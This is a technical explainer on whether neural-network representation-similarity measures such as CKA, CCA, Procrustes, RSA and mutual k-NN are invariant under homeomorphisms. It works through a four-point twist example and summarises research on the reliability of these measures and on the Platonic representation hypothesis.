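# Are representation-similarity measures invariant under homeomorphisms, and what in the activations survives one?

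## Activations, similarity measures and homeomorphisms

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, each made up of units called neurons. For a given input, every neuron produces one number, its activation. A layer's activations form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. To assess whether two layers, or two networks, have learned the same thing, researchers collect these points for many inputs and compute a similarity score. Two well-known scores are centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of similarities between inputs, and canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds combinations of neurons in the two layers that correlate.

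Every representation-similarity score is unaffected by some differences between activations. Most scores, for instance, stay the same when someone renumbers the neurons, which have no natural order. The standard scores are invariant under affine maps (stretches, shears, rotations and shifts) at most, so they are not invariant under every homeomorphism, meaning every continuous change of coordinates that has a continuous inverse. A score that was would return the same value for practically any two sets of recorded activations. Homeomorphisms preserve only topological properties, such as the number of separate pieces and holes in the shape that the activations form.

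### The activation matrix and the score

An activation matrix has one row per input and one column per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CKA for comparing networks, uses X for the activations of one set of neurons on n examples and Y for those of another set on the same examples. The two matrices may have different numbers of columns, so a score can compare a narrow layer with a wide one. But row i of X and row i of Y must come from the same input, because all the evidence of a relation between the two layers comes from this pairing. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) therefore shuffles the rows of Y and recomputes the score to find what it looks like when there is no relation.

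A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes activations for each one, so researchers must choose what each row of the activation matrix represents. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses one row per token position. It records activations at 11 sites inside each layer and keeps the same row order throughout, so a model with L layers yields 11L matrices, any two of which can be compared. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) instead averages over the tokens of a sentence, which leaves one row per sentence.

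In either case the matrix is a finite sample of the representation, which is the map from any input to its activation vector at the chosen layer. A similarity measure is a function s(X, Y) that takes two activation matrices for the same inputs and returns a single number. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) also counts distances as similarity measures, because a low distance expresses the same thing as a high similarity.

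Kornblith and colleagues wanted such a number to find out whether networks that start from different random weights end up with similar representations, whether layers of different architectures correspond, and how much the training data matters. Interpretability researchers now also want to compare representations because networks can solve the same task by different internal computations, some of which generalise better than others. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) argue in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* that telling these computations apart requires a principled comparison of representations.

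Much of the recent work concerns the Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, which holds that networks' representations converge on a shared model of reality as the networks grow. Whether the evidence supports it depends a good deal on the measure. When Gröger and colleagues corrected the scores for layer width and the number of layer pairs searched, the convergence in global scores largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained. Wu and Khosla compared pairs of language models on web text and found that the models' distances had a correlation of about 0.53 when all pairs of inputs counted equally, but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. The two results need not conflict, because the first concerns growth with scale and the second concerns the level of agreement within a pair of models. Interpreting either one requires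 knowing which differences affect the score.

### Invariance under a set of maps

Let f be a map from the space of X's activation vectors to itself, and write f(X) for the matrix that results from applying f to each row of X. Let g do the same for Y. A measure s is invariant under a set of maps if

s(X, Y) = s(f(X), g(Y))

for all X and Y and for all f and g in the set. The choice of f places no restriction on the choice of g, since the two layers may have quite different coordinates. The row-by-row condition means that f acts on one activation vector at a time and treats all of them by the same rule. Reordering the rows of one matrix is therefore not a change of coordinates, and no useful measure should ignore it.

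If Y = X and f is the identity map, the definition gives s(X, X) = s(X, g(X)). The measure scores X against g(X) the same as X against itself, so it cannot detect the changes that g makes. Enlarging the set of allowed maps can only add to the changes that the measure cannot detect.

The allowed maps usually form a group. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) defines this to mean that the set contains the identity map, the composition of any two of its maps, and the inverse of each map. "X and Y differ only by an allowed map" is then an equivalence relation. Without inverses, X could count as a version of Y while Y did not count as a version of X.

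Klabunde and colleagues say that a measure should be invariant to exactly those maps under which one regards the representations as equivalent, and these depend on the case. For example, if the axes of word vectors have a meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", a rotation destroys that meaning. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) describes the choice between arbitrary and fundamental properties as the challenge in measuring similarity, and does not endorse any one measure as the correct one.

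### What makes a map a homeomorphism

A homeomorphism is a continuous, one-to-one map onto its target whose inverse is also continuous. Roughly, a map is continuous if, whenever points approach a limit, their images approach the image of that limit. For example, the map x → x³ on the real line is a homeomorphism because it is continuous, takes every real value exactly once, and has a continuous inverse, the cube root.

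Even this map severely distorts distances. Suppose a layer has a single neuron and three inputs produce the activations 0, 1 and 2, so the middle input is equally far from the other two. Cubing changes the activations to 0, 1 and 8, which preserves their order but puts the middle input seven times as far from one neighbour as from the other.

Two continuous maps in *Continuous Functions*, a chapter of university notes on topology, are not homeomorphisms. The absolute value x → |x| has no inverse because it sends both −2 and 2 to 2. The second map wraps the interval from 0 to 1, including 0 but not 1, once around a circle by sending t to (cos 2πt, sin 2πt). No two points land in the same place, so this map has an inverse, but the inverse is discontinuous. Points just below 1 land next to the image of 0, so the inverse sends nearby points on the circle to opposite ends of the interval.

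Some network layers are homeomorphisms and others are not. *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* shows that multiplication by an invertible matrix, a shift, and tanh applied to each neuron are all homeomorphisms, if the target of tanh is taken to be the open interval from −1 to 1. A tanh layer with an invertible weight matrix is therefore a homeomorphism from its input onto its range. A measure invariant under all homeomorphisms could not distinguish the layer's input from its output, however much the layer had changed the distances between points. The common activation function ReLU is not a homeomorphism, because it maps every negative number to 0.

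### The sets of maps in order

Seven sets of maps matter for comparing activations, and each is a subset of the next. The table describes them as maps from the activation space to itself, with an activation vector x written as a row. The last column gives a map that is in that row's set but not in the set above it.

| Set of maps | What its members do | New at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations | reorder the neurons | |
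| Orthogonal maps | x → xQ, a rotation or reflection | a rotation by 45 degrees |
| Invertible linear maps | x → xA, where A has an inverse | doubling one neuron and no other |
| Affine maps | x → xA + b, where A has an inverse | adding 1 to a neuron |
| Diffeomorphisms | smooth, with a smooth inverse | x → x + x³ for each neuron |
| Homeomorphisms | continuous, with a continuous inverse | x → x³ for each neuron |
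| Bijections | one-to-one and onto, nothing more | exchanging two points and leaving the rest alone |

Cubing is not a diffeomorphism because its inverse, the cube root, has no derivative at one point, 0, where its tangent is vertical.

Orthogonal maps preserve all distances and angles between activation vectors. Invertible linear and affine maps can change both but keep straight lines straight. Diffeomorphisms can bend lines smoothly, homeomorphisms can also give them sharp corners, and bijections can scatter a line's points anywhere.

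Uniform scaling and translation do not have rows of their own. Uniform scaling multiplies all activations by the same positive number. It is an invertible linear map but not an orthogonal one, because doubling every activation doubles every distance. Translation adds the same vector to every activation vector. It preserves distances but moves the origin, so it enters only with the affine maps. A measure can be invariant to rotations, uniform scaling and translations and still change when the activations are stretched along one axis. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a measure invariant to both orthogonal maps and separate scaling of each neuron is invariant to every invertible linear map, since any invertible matrix is the product of an orthogonal map, a stretch along the axes and a second orthogonal map.

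Because the sets of maps are nested, a measure that is not invariant under one of them is not invariant under any larger one. CKA changes when the activations are stretched along one axis, which is an invertible linear map and hence a homeomorphism, so CKA is not invariant under homeomorphisms. CCA is invariant under affine maps, so only a non-linear map can show that it fails too. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues record six kinds of invariance for each measure, and they note that their list of groups is not exhaustive. The broadest of the six is invariance to affine maps, the most general group that researchers typically consider, but this group is still far smaller than the group of homeomorphisms.

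### Two meanings of reparametrisation

People also call a change of coordinates a reparametrisation, but that word covers two operations. One changes the coordinates of the activations. If φ is the representation, this operation replaces φ(input) with f(φ(input)) in each row of the activation matrix. Invariance under homeomorphisms, as defined above, concerns this operation. The rest of the network can sometimes compensate for the change. For example, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) multiplies the activations by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

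The other operation changes the coordinates that describe the inputs. Suppose the inputs are photographs of a cup on a turntable. One person labels them by the angle in degrees, another in radians, a third on some warped scale. Photograph 17 is still photograph 17 and produces the same activation vector, so the activation matrix does not change at all. Any measure that works from X and Y alone is invariant to this kind of reparametrisation, for the trivial reason that it never uses the labels. (If the third person goes on to take new photographs at even steps of the warped scale, the matrix will change, but then the sample of inputs has changed too.)

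Invariance to input coordinates is not trivial for methods that use derivatives with respect to the input. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino's metric similarity analysis compares how strongly two networks stretch small steps between inputs, and the numbers that describe a small step depend on the input coordinates. They therefore prove invariance to rotations of the activation space and to changes of input coordinates separately. Their paper uses "coordinate invariance" for the second result, which does not make the method invariant to homeomorphisms of the activations. Such invariance would defeat the method's purpose, because it is meant to detect uneven stretching and a typical homeomorphism stretches unevenly.

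### The whole space or only the occupied part

A layer's activations rarely fill their space. Over all the inputs the network might receive, they occupy a subset of it, perhaps a curved sheet or a few separate clusters. A homeomorphism between two layers can therefore mean one between their whole activation spaces, called an ambient homeomorphism, or one between only the occupied sets. An ambient homeomorphism always restricts to a homeomorphism from the occupied set onto its image, but a homeomorphism between occupied sets may not extend to an ambient one. It cannot when the layers differ in width, because Euclidean spaces of different dimension are never homeomorphic. For example, the activations of a two-neuron layer may fill a flat square, while those of a three-neuron layer form the same square rolled up like a Swiss roll. Unrolling the sheet is a homeomorphism between the occupied sets,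 even though the plane and three-dimensional space are not homeomorphic.

Even in spaces of equal dimension, two sets can be homeomorphic without any homeomorphism of the whole space taking one to the other. ProofWiki's *Superspace of Homeomorphic Subspaces may not have Homeomorphism to Itself* gives an example on the line, where one set is the point 0, the interval from 1 to 2 and the point 3, and the other is the interval from 0 to 1 and the points 2 and 3. The sets are homeomorphic because each is an interval and two single points. But a homeomorphism of the whole line either preserves or reverses order, so it can't move the interval from between the two points to one side of them.

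The same thing happens with two rings in three dimensions, where it affects what a network can compute. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) considers two interlocked circles, each belonging to a different class. As a set, the interlocked pair is homeomorphic to a pair of unlinked circles. The linking number, which counts how often one curve winds through the other, is 1 or −1 for the first pair and 0 for the second, and a homeomorphism of three-dimensional space can change only its sign. Ren and Lim prove that no plane can separate two curves with a nonzero linking number. A linear classifier can therefore succeed on one layer and fail on another even though the sets that the activations occupy in the two layers are homeomorphic, class by class. Extra dimensions loosen this constraint, and any knot can be untied in four dimensions. However, surfaces of dimension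 m and n can still link in a space of dimension m + n + 1, as two spheres can in five dimensions.

Invariance under ambient homeomorphisms is the weaker requirement for a similarity measure, because every ambient homeomorphism restricts to a homeomorphism between occupied sets. A measure that is not invariant under ambient homeomorphisms therefore fails both requirements. A counterexample can use a simple map, such as cubing each neuron's activation, which is an ambient homeomorphism for a layer of any width.

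## What CKA, canonical correlation and other standard measures are invariant to

Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly rescaling the activations leaves most standard similarity measures unchanged. But a homeomorphism that swaps two points out of four changes all of these scores, including CCA. This example is small enough to work by hand to see how each formula responds.

### Four inputs and a twist of the plane

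Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the inputs A, B, C and D produce activations at the four corners of a square. Suppose we twist the plane around the point (−1, 0), which lies halfway between C and D. Every point within distance 1 of this centre turns by 180 degrees. The angle falls steadily to zero between distances 1 and 2, and points further out do not move. C and D are at distance 1, so they swap places. A and B are at distance √5, about 2.24, so they stay where they are.

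| Input | Before the twist (X) | After the twist (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| B | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| C | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| D | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The twist is an ambient homeomorphism because the angle changes continuously with distance from the centre, and turning each ring back by its own angle undoes the twist. The angle has kinks at distances 1 and 2, but a smooth taper would move the four points in the same way, so the example also rules out invariance under diffeomorphisms.

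An invariant measure would give the same score for X and Y as for X and itself, which is 1 for all the similarities below and 0 for the distances.

### Scores that compare tables of similarities

Linear CKA begins by subtracting each column's mean, so a shift of all the activations has no effect. It then forms XXᵀ, a table that holds the dot product of the activation vectors for every pair of inputs, and does the same for Y. The score is the overlap of the two tables divided by their sizes. Kornblith and colleagues show that it simplifies to

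CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Uniform scaling cancels between the top and the bottom. An orthogonal map Q also has no effect, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. With a general invertible matrix A the table becomes XAAᵀXᵀ, which is usually different. For example, tripling the first neuron's activations in the square and comparing the result with the original gives a CKA of 0.78.

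For the twist, the only non-zero entry of YᵀX is 4, so the numerator is 16. XᵀX and YᵀY each have two 4s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has norm √32 and the denominator is 32. Linear CKA is therefore 0.5.

CKA with a Gaussian kernel, also called a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, replaces each dot product by

K(i, j) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where xᵢ is the activation vector of input i. This value is near 1 for inputs that lie close together and near 0 for distant ones, and the bandwidth σ sets the scale. If L is the corresponding table for Y and H is the matrix that subtracts means, the score is tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) tr(LHLH)), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only distances enter, so rotations, reflections and shifts have no effect. Uniform scaling has no effect if σ grows with the data, as it does when σ is a fixed fraction of the median distance between inputs.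 With a fixed σ, doubling the activations changes the score.

The twist gives an RBF CKA of 0.72 when σ equals the median distance. When σ is 0.2 times the median, the score differs from 1 by less than one part in a billion. As σ shrinks, the kernel table approaches the identity matrix for any set of distinct points. Any two representations would then score near 1, so a small bandwidth does not make CKA invariant in a useful sense.

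Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each representation and correlates the two lists. Gröger and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. With Euclidean distances, this version of RSA is invariant to rotations, reflections, shifts, uniform scaling and any other change that preserves that order. In the square, the two diagonals are the long distances. They join A to D and B to C before the twist, but A to C and B to D afterwards, so no pair is far apart in both representations and the correlation is −0.5.

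The invariances of RSA depend on the distance used. A common choice is one minus the correlation between two activation vectors, taken across neurons. This correlation is computed after subtracting each vector's mean over the neurons, and a rotation can change that mean. So RSA with this distance is invariant to permutations of the neurons but not to rotations in general.

### CCA, its variants and linear regression

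CCA finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This gives one canonical correlation ρ₁, ρ₂, … for each neuron of the narrower layer, and researchers usually report their mean or mean square. The mean square is ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖² / p, where p is the width of the narrower layer and the columns of Q_X and Q_Y are orthonormal bases for the column spaces of X and Y after centring.

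The columns of XA span the same space as the columns of X, so by this formula the canonical correlations stay the same for every invertible A. Centring extends the invariance to all invertible affine maps. A non-linear map generally changes the space. In the twist, the first neuron keeps its values, so ρ₁ = 1. The second neuron's values change from (1, −1, 1, −1) to (1, −1, −1, 1), which correlate with neither column of X, so ρ₂ = 0. Cubing also lowers CCA. When a single neuron's activations change from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 8, the canonical correlation is 0.92.

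Kornblith and colleagues write both CKA and CCA as sums over pairs of principal components, one from X and one from Y. Principal components are the directions of greatest variance, in order. CCA counts every pair equally, while linear CKA weights each pair by the variances of its two components. Much of the later argument about the two measures concerns these weights.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the principal components with the least variance, typically keeping enough to account for 99% of the total, and then runs CCA on the rest. It is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the map leaves the retained subspace unchanged. For example, SVCCA gives a mean correlation of 0.5 for the twist. If the second neuron of X is first shrunk by a factor of 20, it accounts for only 0.25% of the variance and SVCCA drops it. The score then rises to 1 because the remaining neuron matches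 perfectly.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the components and takes a weighted mean of their correlations, Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ. Kornblith and colleagues define αᵢ as the sum over neurons of |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|, where hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum that CCA finds and xⱼ is the column of activations of neuron j. Because the absolute values are taken neuron by neuron, rotating the axes changes the weights, so this version is not invariant even to orthogonal maps. Gröger and colleagues follow the original implementation, which sums the absolute values of hᵢ over the inputs. An invertible linear map leaves hᵢ unchanged, so their version has the same invariance as CCA. Two papers that report "PWCCA" may therefore have used measures with different invariances.

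Linear regression gives a simpler score, ‖Q_YᵀX‖² / ‖X‖², the share of X's variance that the best linear prediction from Y explains. The score depends on Y only through the space its columns span, so it stays the same under any invertible linear map of Y. Stretching X does change the score, because it changes how much each neuron contributes to the total variance. For the twist, the score is 0.5, since Y predicts one neuron perfectly and the other not at all.

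### Procrustes and the generalised shape metrics

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the distance between two matrices after the best rotation or reflection of one of them, min ‖X − YQ‖ over orthogonal Q. Its square is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The measure is invariant to orthogonal maps, to shifts if the matrices are centred, and to uniform scaling if each matrix is also divided by its norm. With both steps, the squared distance ranges from 0 to 2, and it is 1 for the twist.

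*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* extends this recipe. The method applies a fixed preprocessing step to each matrix, then minimises the distance over a chosen group of linear maps. If the group contains only permutations, the result is a strict neuron-by-neuron comparison. If it contains all rotations and reflections, the result is the Procrustes distance. For invariance to all invertible linear maps, the preprocessing whitens the activations, rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction. Partial whitening gives a range of measures between Procrustes and CCA.

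The resulting distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. Clustering methods rely on this property, which the usual versions of CCA, CKA and RSA lack. Taking the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation gives a version of CCA that has it. This distance is 60 degrees for the twist and 0 for identical representations.

The recipe requires every map in the group to preserve distances after preprocessing. Whitening achieves this for invertible linear maps because if two matrices differ by such a map, their whitened versions differ only by an orthogonal map, which preserves distances. No standard measure has a preprocessing step that does the same for all homeomorphisms.

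### Overlap of nearest neighbours, and the invariances together

Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mutual k-NN) finds the k inputs closest to each input in X and the k closest in Y, then averages the fraction that the two sets share. It uses distances only to determine which inputs are among the k nearest. In the square with k = 2, A's neighbours are B and C before the twist and B and D after it. Each of the other inputs also keeps one of its two neighbours, so the overlap is 0.5.

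The table collects the invariances. Permutations of the neurons leave every measure in it unchanged, as do shifts, given centring or Euclidean distances.

| Measure | Orthogonal maps | Uniform scaling | Invertible linear maps | Twist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 0.5 |
| RBF CKA | yes | if σ scales with the data | no | 0.72 (σ = median) |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | 1 and 0, mean 0.5 |
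| SVCCA | yes | yes | if the retained subspace is unchanged | 0.5 |
| PWCCA, weights from neurons | no | yes | no | 0.5 |
| Linear regression of X on Y | yes | yes | for Y only | 0.5 |
| Procrustes, squared distance | yes | if normalised | no | 1 (invariant: 0) |
| RSA, Euclidean distances | yes | yes | no | −0.5 |
| Mutual k-NN | yes | yes | no | 0.5 (k = 2) |

The table leaves out mutual information, which every invertible map preserves, and measures built from topology.

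### The case for CKA, and later tests

Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that similarity measures should be invariant to invertible linear maps, and used CCA for that reason. Kornblith and colleagues objected that such a measure gives the same value for any layer with at least as many neurons as there are inputs. They also argued that the invariance discards important information, because gradient descent learns fastest along directions of large variance, and networks trained from different random weights have similar large principal components.

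Their main test used ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer architecture and different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, at most 15.1% with SVCCA, 11.1% with PWCCA and at most 10.6% with CCA. The gap was much smaller on Transformers, where all the measures did clearly better than chance. The test assumes that layers at the same depth should match.

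In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) replaced this assumption with measured differences in behaviour. They required a measure to detect changes that affect what a network can do and to be unaffected by other changes. PWCCA failed a first test of the second requirement. It put the seventh layers of two BERT language models with different random seeds further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

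CKA failed the first requirement. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the CKA distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between models trained from different seeds. They had to delete 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a linear sentiment classifier trained on the layer had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes reached its threshold after they deleted about 85% of the components, and PWCCA after about 55%.

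They then turned the idea into a benchmark. Across a collection of networks, they computed the rank correlation between each network's distance from a reference network, according to a given measure, and its difference in accuracy from that reference. Some of the results for language models follow.

| What varied | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth | sentiment classifier | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
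| Seed and deleted components | sentiment classifier | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes is close to the best measure in every row, while CKA and PWCCA each fall behind in at least one. The networks in the third row differed only in their fine-tuning seed, yet they behaved differently on unusual inputs, and the measures partly tracked that difference. So some of the sensitivity to random seeds that counted against CCA in the layer-matching test was sensitivity to real differences between networks. The last two rows show that all of the measures may reveal very little about behaviour outside the training distribution.

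Ding and colleagues explain the pattern with a case in which two representations have the same principal directions but different amounts of variance along them. CCA gives a distance of zero however much the variances differ. CKA distance depends mostly on the few directions with the most variance. Procrustes adds up the squared differences between the singular values, so directions with moderate variance also count. CCA's larger set of invariances is therefore a plausible cause of its trouble with seeds, because it gives as much weight to noise in a minor direction as to agreement in a major one.

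The later benchmark *ReSi* (2024) extended this approach. It tests whether measures track differences in models' predictions and whether the measures can distinguish groups of models designed to be similar within each group and different between groups.

### Changes that leave classification intact

Linear CKA can also fall sharply when classification is unaffected. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some of the activation vectors all move by the same distance c in the same direction. They proved that as c grows, linear CKA between the original and the altered matrix tends to

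(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖mean of the unmoved points‖² / mean of ‖x‖²) · √D

where ρ is the share of points that do not move and D is an effective number of dimensions, equal to 1 when all the variance lies along one line and to the number of neurons when it is spread equally. The direction of the move makes no difference. If C and D move away from A and B in the square, for instance, the limit is 1 · (1/2) · √2, or 0.71. When the shift is large enough, the table for the altered activations records little except which inputs moved.

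An ambient homeomorphism can lower CKA by translating one group of points away from the rest, even though it keeps the two groups separate and preserves the shape of each. Suppose a plane separates the moved points from the unmoved ones, with a gap around it, and the move does not carry points back towards the plane. Then the map x → x + c·h(w·x)·v is an ambient homeomorphism that performs the translation, where v is the direction of the move, w is perpendicular to the plane and h rises continuously from 0 to 1 across the gap.

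Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cube away from the other. Linear CKA and RBF CKA with the larger bandwidths quickly fell below 0.2. RBF CKA with σ at 0.2 times the median distance did not change, probably because its kernel matrix is close to the identity in so many dimensions, as it was for the square.

They then took a trained image classifier's last-layer activations for 10,000 images and shifted one class without crossing any boundary between classes. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell towards 0, although a single linear classifier still labelled both sets with more than 90% accuracy. Shifting the activations of just one image could have a similar effect, but only over a very large distance.

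Finally, they retrained a network to produce whatever pattern of CKA scores between layers they chose, while keeping its outputs close to the original. They could make all its layers look alike or all look different, and accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% in one case and 85.4% in the other. They also produced score maps shaped like a Christmas tree and a goblin. In a network whose layers now looked alike, they found that training had pushed part of a single class far away from the rest, much as in the theorem.

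These experiments show that a low CKA is not evidence of different classification behaviour, nor is a high one evidence of similar processing. They do not show that ordinary training often produces such shifts. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that the problematic changes may never occur in many applications, and recommend using several measures together.

### What the scores imply about linear decoding

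Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, offer a reason for the choice of invariances, which might otherwise seem arbitrary. They consider linear decoding, which uses a weighted sum of the neurons' activations to reproduce a target number for each input. They point out that the usual measures are invariant to nearly the same changes that leave a decoder's accuracy unchanged. For example, a decoder with a constant term and a penalty on large weights does equally well after the activations are rotated or shifted. If a later layer can readily use whatever is linearly decodable, it makes sense for a similarity measure to ignore these changes and no others.

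Some similarity scores are exactly, up to normalisation, the average dot product between linear readouts from two layers, X and Y. Each layer's readout, Xw for X, is the one that best matches a target z, subject to a penalty on w. The average is over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It gives linear CKA if the penalty is on the size of the weights, and the mean squared canonical correlation if the penalty is on the size of the readout and the layers have equal width.

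The measures have different invariances because they use different penalties. Rotating the activations rotates the best weights without changing their length. Stretching a neuron's activations lets a smaller weight produce the same output, which affects the measure only if the penalty depends on the size of the weights. CKA therefore changes under stretching, but CCA does not.

Linear decoding also gives the 0.5 in the four-point example a concrete meaning. Before the twist, a linear decoder can separate A and B from C and D, and can also separate A and C from B and D. After the twist, only one of these two independent splits is still possible. The decoder can separate A and B from C and D as easily as before, but it can't separate A and C from B and D, because each of those pairs now sits at opposite corners of the square. A measure invariant under homeomorphisms could not detect this loss.

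Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations guarantees similar readouts on average. But representations with similar readouts on average can still have a large Procrustes distance when the difference between their similarity tables is spread over many dimensions.

The results of Davari and colleagues fit this account. Once a group of points has moved far away, the direction of the move is the easiest thing to decode, so it dominates the best readouts for random targets. The targets the network was trained on may remain just as easy to separate. CKA averages over all possible tasks, but a network performs only a few of them. The argument also uses linear decodability as a proxy for function, which Harvey and colleagues acknowledge may be imperfect. Several more layers could recover the split that the twist hides from a linear decoder.

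### Correcting the scores for chance

A score also needs a baseline, since unrelated representations rarely score zero. In the four-point example, there are 24 ways to assign A, B, C and D to the corners of the square. Eight are rotations or reflections of the original and give a CKA of 1 with it, and the other sixteen give 0.5. The average over random assignments is 0.67, so a CKA of 0.5 is below chance here and is the lowest value any assignment gives.

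Gröger and colleagues show that the baseline for linear CKA grows roughly as the number of neurons divided by the number of inputs. In very wide layers, random activation vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so every similarity table approaches the identity matrix. They prove that, in one model of two representations with a shared signal, widening the layers pushes the measured CKA towards 1, whatever the true value. The baseline for mutual k-NN is k/(n − 1) for n inputs, regardless of width. RSA's baseline stayed near zero in their simulations.

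Depth also inflates scores because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. The maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one, and deeper networks have more pairs to compare.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the rows of Y, typically 200 to 500 times, which gives a threshold τ that unrelated representations would exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ. If the reported number is a maximum over layers, each shuffle has to be applied to every layer and the maximum taken again.

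They tested the Platonic representation hypothesis this way on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching text. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes, tested on a smaller set of models, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual k-NN with k = 10, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. A comparison of video and language models showed the same contrast.

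This is the basis of the paper's Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs they represent as near each other. The paper adds that the networks do not seem to agree on the distances themselves, because RBF CKA with a small bandwidth showed no alignment after calibration.

The finding concerns the trend. Global similarity itself remained, with all 204 pairs more similar than chance on both global and neighbourhood measures. How much of the global trend remains depends on the formula: it is −0.01 with a version of CKA designed to remove bias and 0.45 with ordinary linear CKA.

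### Why nearest neighbours are not a topological property

A homeomorphism can change mutual k-NN, although Gröger and colleagues describe the measure as capturing local topology. In topology, a neighbourhood of a point is any set that contains all points within some distance of it, however small. Homeomorphisms preserve these neighbourhoods, but they can change the order of the distances between inputs, which determines each input's k nearest neighbours. Suppose one neuron has activations 0, 3 and 5 for three inputs. The middle input's nearest neighbour is the one at 5. Cubing, which is a homeomorphism of the real line, turns the activations into 0, 27 and 125, and the middle input's nearest neighbour is now the one at 0.

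A larger sample brings the neighbours closer but does not remove the problem. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a plane and k is large but still a small share of the sample. The k nearest inputs to a point then fill a disc around it. After the first coordinate is tripled, the k nearest are the inputs that originally filled an ellipse of the same area, three times as long as it is wide. The disc and the ellipse share exactly two thirds of their area, so mutual k-NN between the original and the stretched activations stays near 0.67 however dense the sample is, even though the map is linear and among the mildest homeomorphisms that change shape.

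## Why full invariance makes a measure constant on finite data

On a finite set of inputs, a measure that ignores enough changes of coordinates gives the same value for all representations. This happens with invertible linear maps once a layer has as many neurons as there are inputs, and with homeomorphisms in every layer with at least two neurons, however many inputs there are.

### Invertible linear maps and wide layers

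Theorem 1 of Kornblith and colleagues concerns two n × p activation matrices X and Y of rank n. Rank n means that no row is a weighted sum of the other rows, which requires at least as many neurons as inputs. If s is invariant under invertible linear maps of its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every matrix Z. The proof finds an invertible matrix A that turns X into Y:

1. Add p − n rows to X, independent of its own rows and of each other. The result X′ is a square matrix with an inverse.
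2. Extend Y to an invertible square matrix Y′ in the same way.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
4. The top n rows of that equation are XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Every wide layer of full rank therefore gets the same score against Z, whether its activations come from a trained network or a random number generator.

If the measure is also invariant to shifts, n − 1 neurons are enough. For instance, an affine map can carry any triangle in the plane to any other, so with three inputs and two-neuron layers, both canonical correlations are 1 unless either layer's three points lie on a line. With the 1,024 images that Gröger and colleagues used, CCA between two layers of 1,023 or more neurons would be 1 if both had the highest possible rank after centring. The theorem requires invariance in only one argument, so it also applies to linear regression, where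 a wide enough Y predicts any X perfectly.

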